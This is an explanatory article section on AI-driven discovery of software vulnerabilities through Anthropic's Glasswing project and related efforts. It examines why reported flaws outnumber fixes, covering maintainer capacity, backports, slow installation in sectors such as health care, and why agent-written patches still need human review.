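Critics doubt even these numbers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, not 629. The ledger withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity also found that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries were duplicates, and that Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September but marked only 15 more as fixed.

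The security writer Bruce Schneier objected earlier that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that outsiders couldn't check the data (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has since published the ledger and the details of many older findings, so outsiders can now check some of the data, but his objection about patches is still valid.

The number of valid findings can also overstate their importance. According to Poireault, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but that figure isn't directly comparable. It includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and most of Anthropic's reports to maintainers never went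 through the firms. Curl is also only one project, and security researchers have studied it closely for years.

### Why more flaws are found than fixed

Confirming a flaw is usually easier than confirming a repair. A computer can run a proof of concept in seconds, but no set of tests can fully confirm a patch, because the patch must also preserve behaviour that only the maintainers may know about. More computing power therefore helps to find more flaws, but repairing them depends on people who know the program.

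Many projects have few such people. Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP, which runs a large part of the web, depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time. Anthropic says in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

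Companies patch their own code much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software.

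Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company's staff can change their own code at once, while a flaw in open-source code has to be reported to a volunteer through a disclosure process. The flaws may also differ in difficulty, and nobody has published a check of the 2,100 patches. Still, the models' ability seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because Opus 4.7 did so well in the commercial setting despite being less capable than Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

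The quality and number of reports probably matter too. Maintainers had fixed 36 of FuzzingBrain's 62 flaws by February, although the team had sent more than 40 of its reports only in January. The team averaged between two and three reports per project, compared with more than seven for Glasswing. It found that maintainers fixed flaws fastest when a report included a short reproduction and a proposed patch. Results still varied widely by project. Maintainers had fixed all three flaws in Apache Avro, a data library, but none of the five in BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux.

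### Release and installation

A maintainer who accepts a patch normally adds it to the newest development version. Many users run older releases, so someone must also adapt the patch to each version the project still supports. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where nobody does this, leaving a released version vulnerable even though the project's main code contains the fix. Agents could help adapt patches, since moving a known repair to similar code is a narrower task than diagnosing a new flaw.

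Users can take a long time to install a fix after its release. At the contest's closing event, a US health official said that patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days in most other industries, CyberScoop reported. Hospitals can't simply restart equipment that patients depend on, and much of it is old and specialised. Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the patches for the flaws it counts as patched.

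Attackers also study released patches and other public clues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument that agents speed up this work, making slow releases and updates more dangerous.

The contest's finalists have had trouble reaching the organisations with the slowest updates. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in a project with the US health department. It had to build an entirely new system, because the software in these devices usually comes as machine code.

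### Whether defence can run without people

Supporters of automatic patching can point out that many flaws, such as the 4,458 reported ones in Glasswing's backlog, would otherwise get no patch. A maintainer with one free evening may not be able to diagnose a flaw from scratch but may have time to review a short patch with a clear explanation and a test. If the agent's patch is wrong, the maintainer loses some time, but users are no worse off as long as somebody notices the mistake.

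The same tools could help with installation. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that infrastructure operators are especially interested in the systems' ability to validate patches, because they struggle to test updates on highly customised equipment. An agent that could show an update won't break a particular machine might shorten the wait more than one that writes the patch a week earlier.

The opposing view is that faster patch writing changes little while people still have to review and install the result. The published waiting times allow a rough calculation. Suppose a patch takes 14 days to write and installation then takes as long as the health official said:

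```
share of the total wait saved if an agent writes the patch instantly

most industries:  14 / (14 + 60)  = 19%
                  14 / (14 + 90)  = 13%
health care:      14 / (14 + 491) =  3%
```

These figures assume that the official's waiting times begin when a patch is available. If so, even a perfect patching agent would remove less than a fifth of the delay for flaws that somebody would have patched in two weeks anyway. For a flaw that would have sat in a backlog for a year, an acceptable patch could remove most of the wait. The two views are therefore partly about different software, and automatic patching would help most in neglected projects whose users update quickly.

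Anthropic's plans fit the second view. The company says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes into use. Google's programme for open-source projects also keeps its human reviewers.

Removing the reviewers would save the most time, but current tests aren't good enough to replace them. On the contest's vulnerabilities, about one in five patches that passed the automatic checks was still wrong, even for the best agents of February 2026. Releasing every passing patch would regularly leave users with a vulnerability they thought was fixed, or break something that used to work.

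The risk of using an agent's patch without review depends on who installs it. A company that runs a web service can try a patch on a few servers, watch for problems and reverse it within minutes, so it might reasonably let an agent patch minor flaws without review. The maintainers of a widely used library can't recall a bad release from everyone who has installed it, and a hospital can't test a patch on its patients' equipment.
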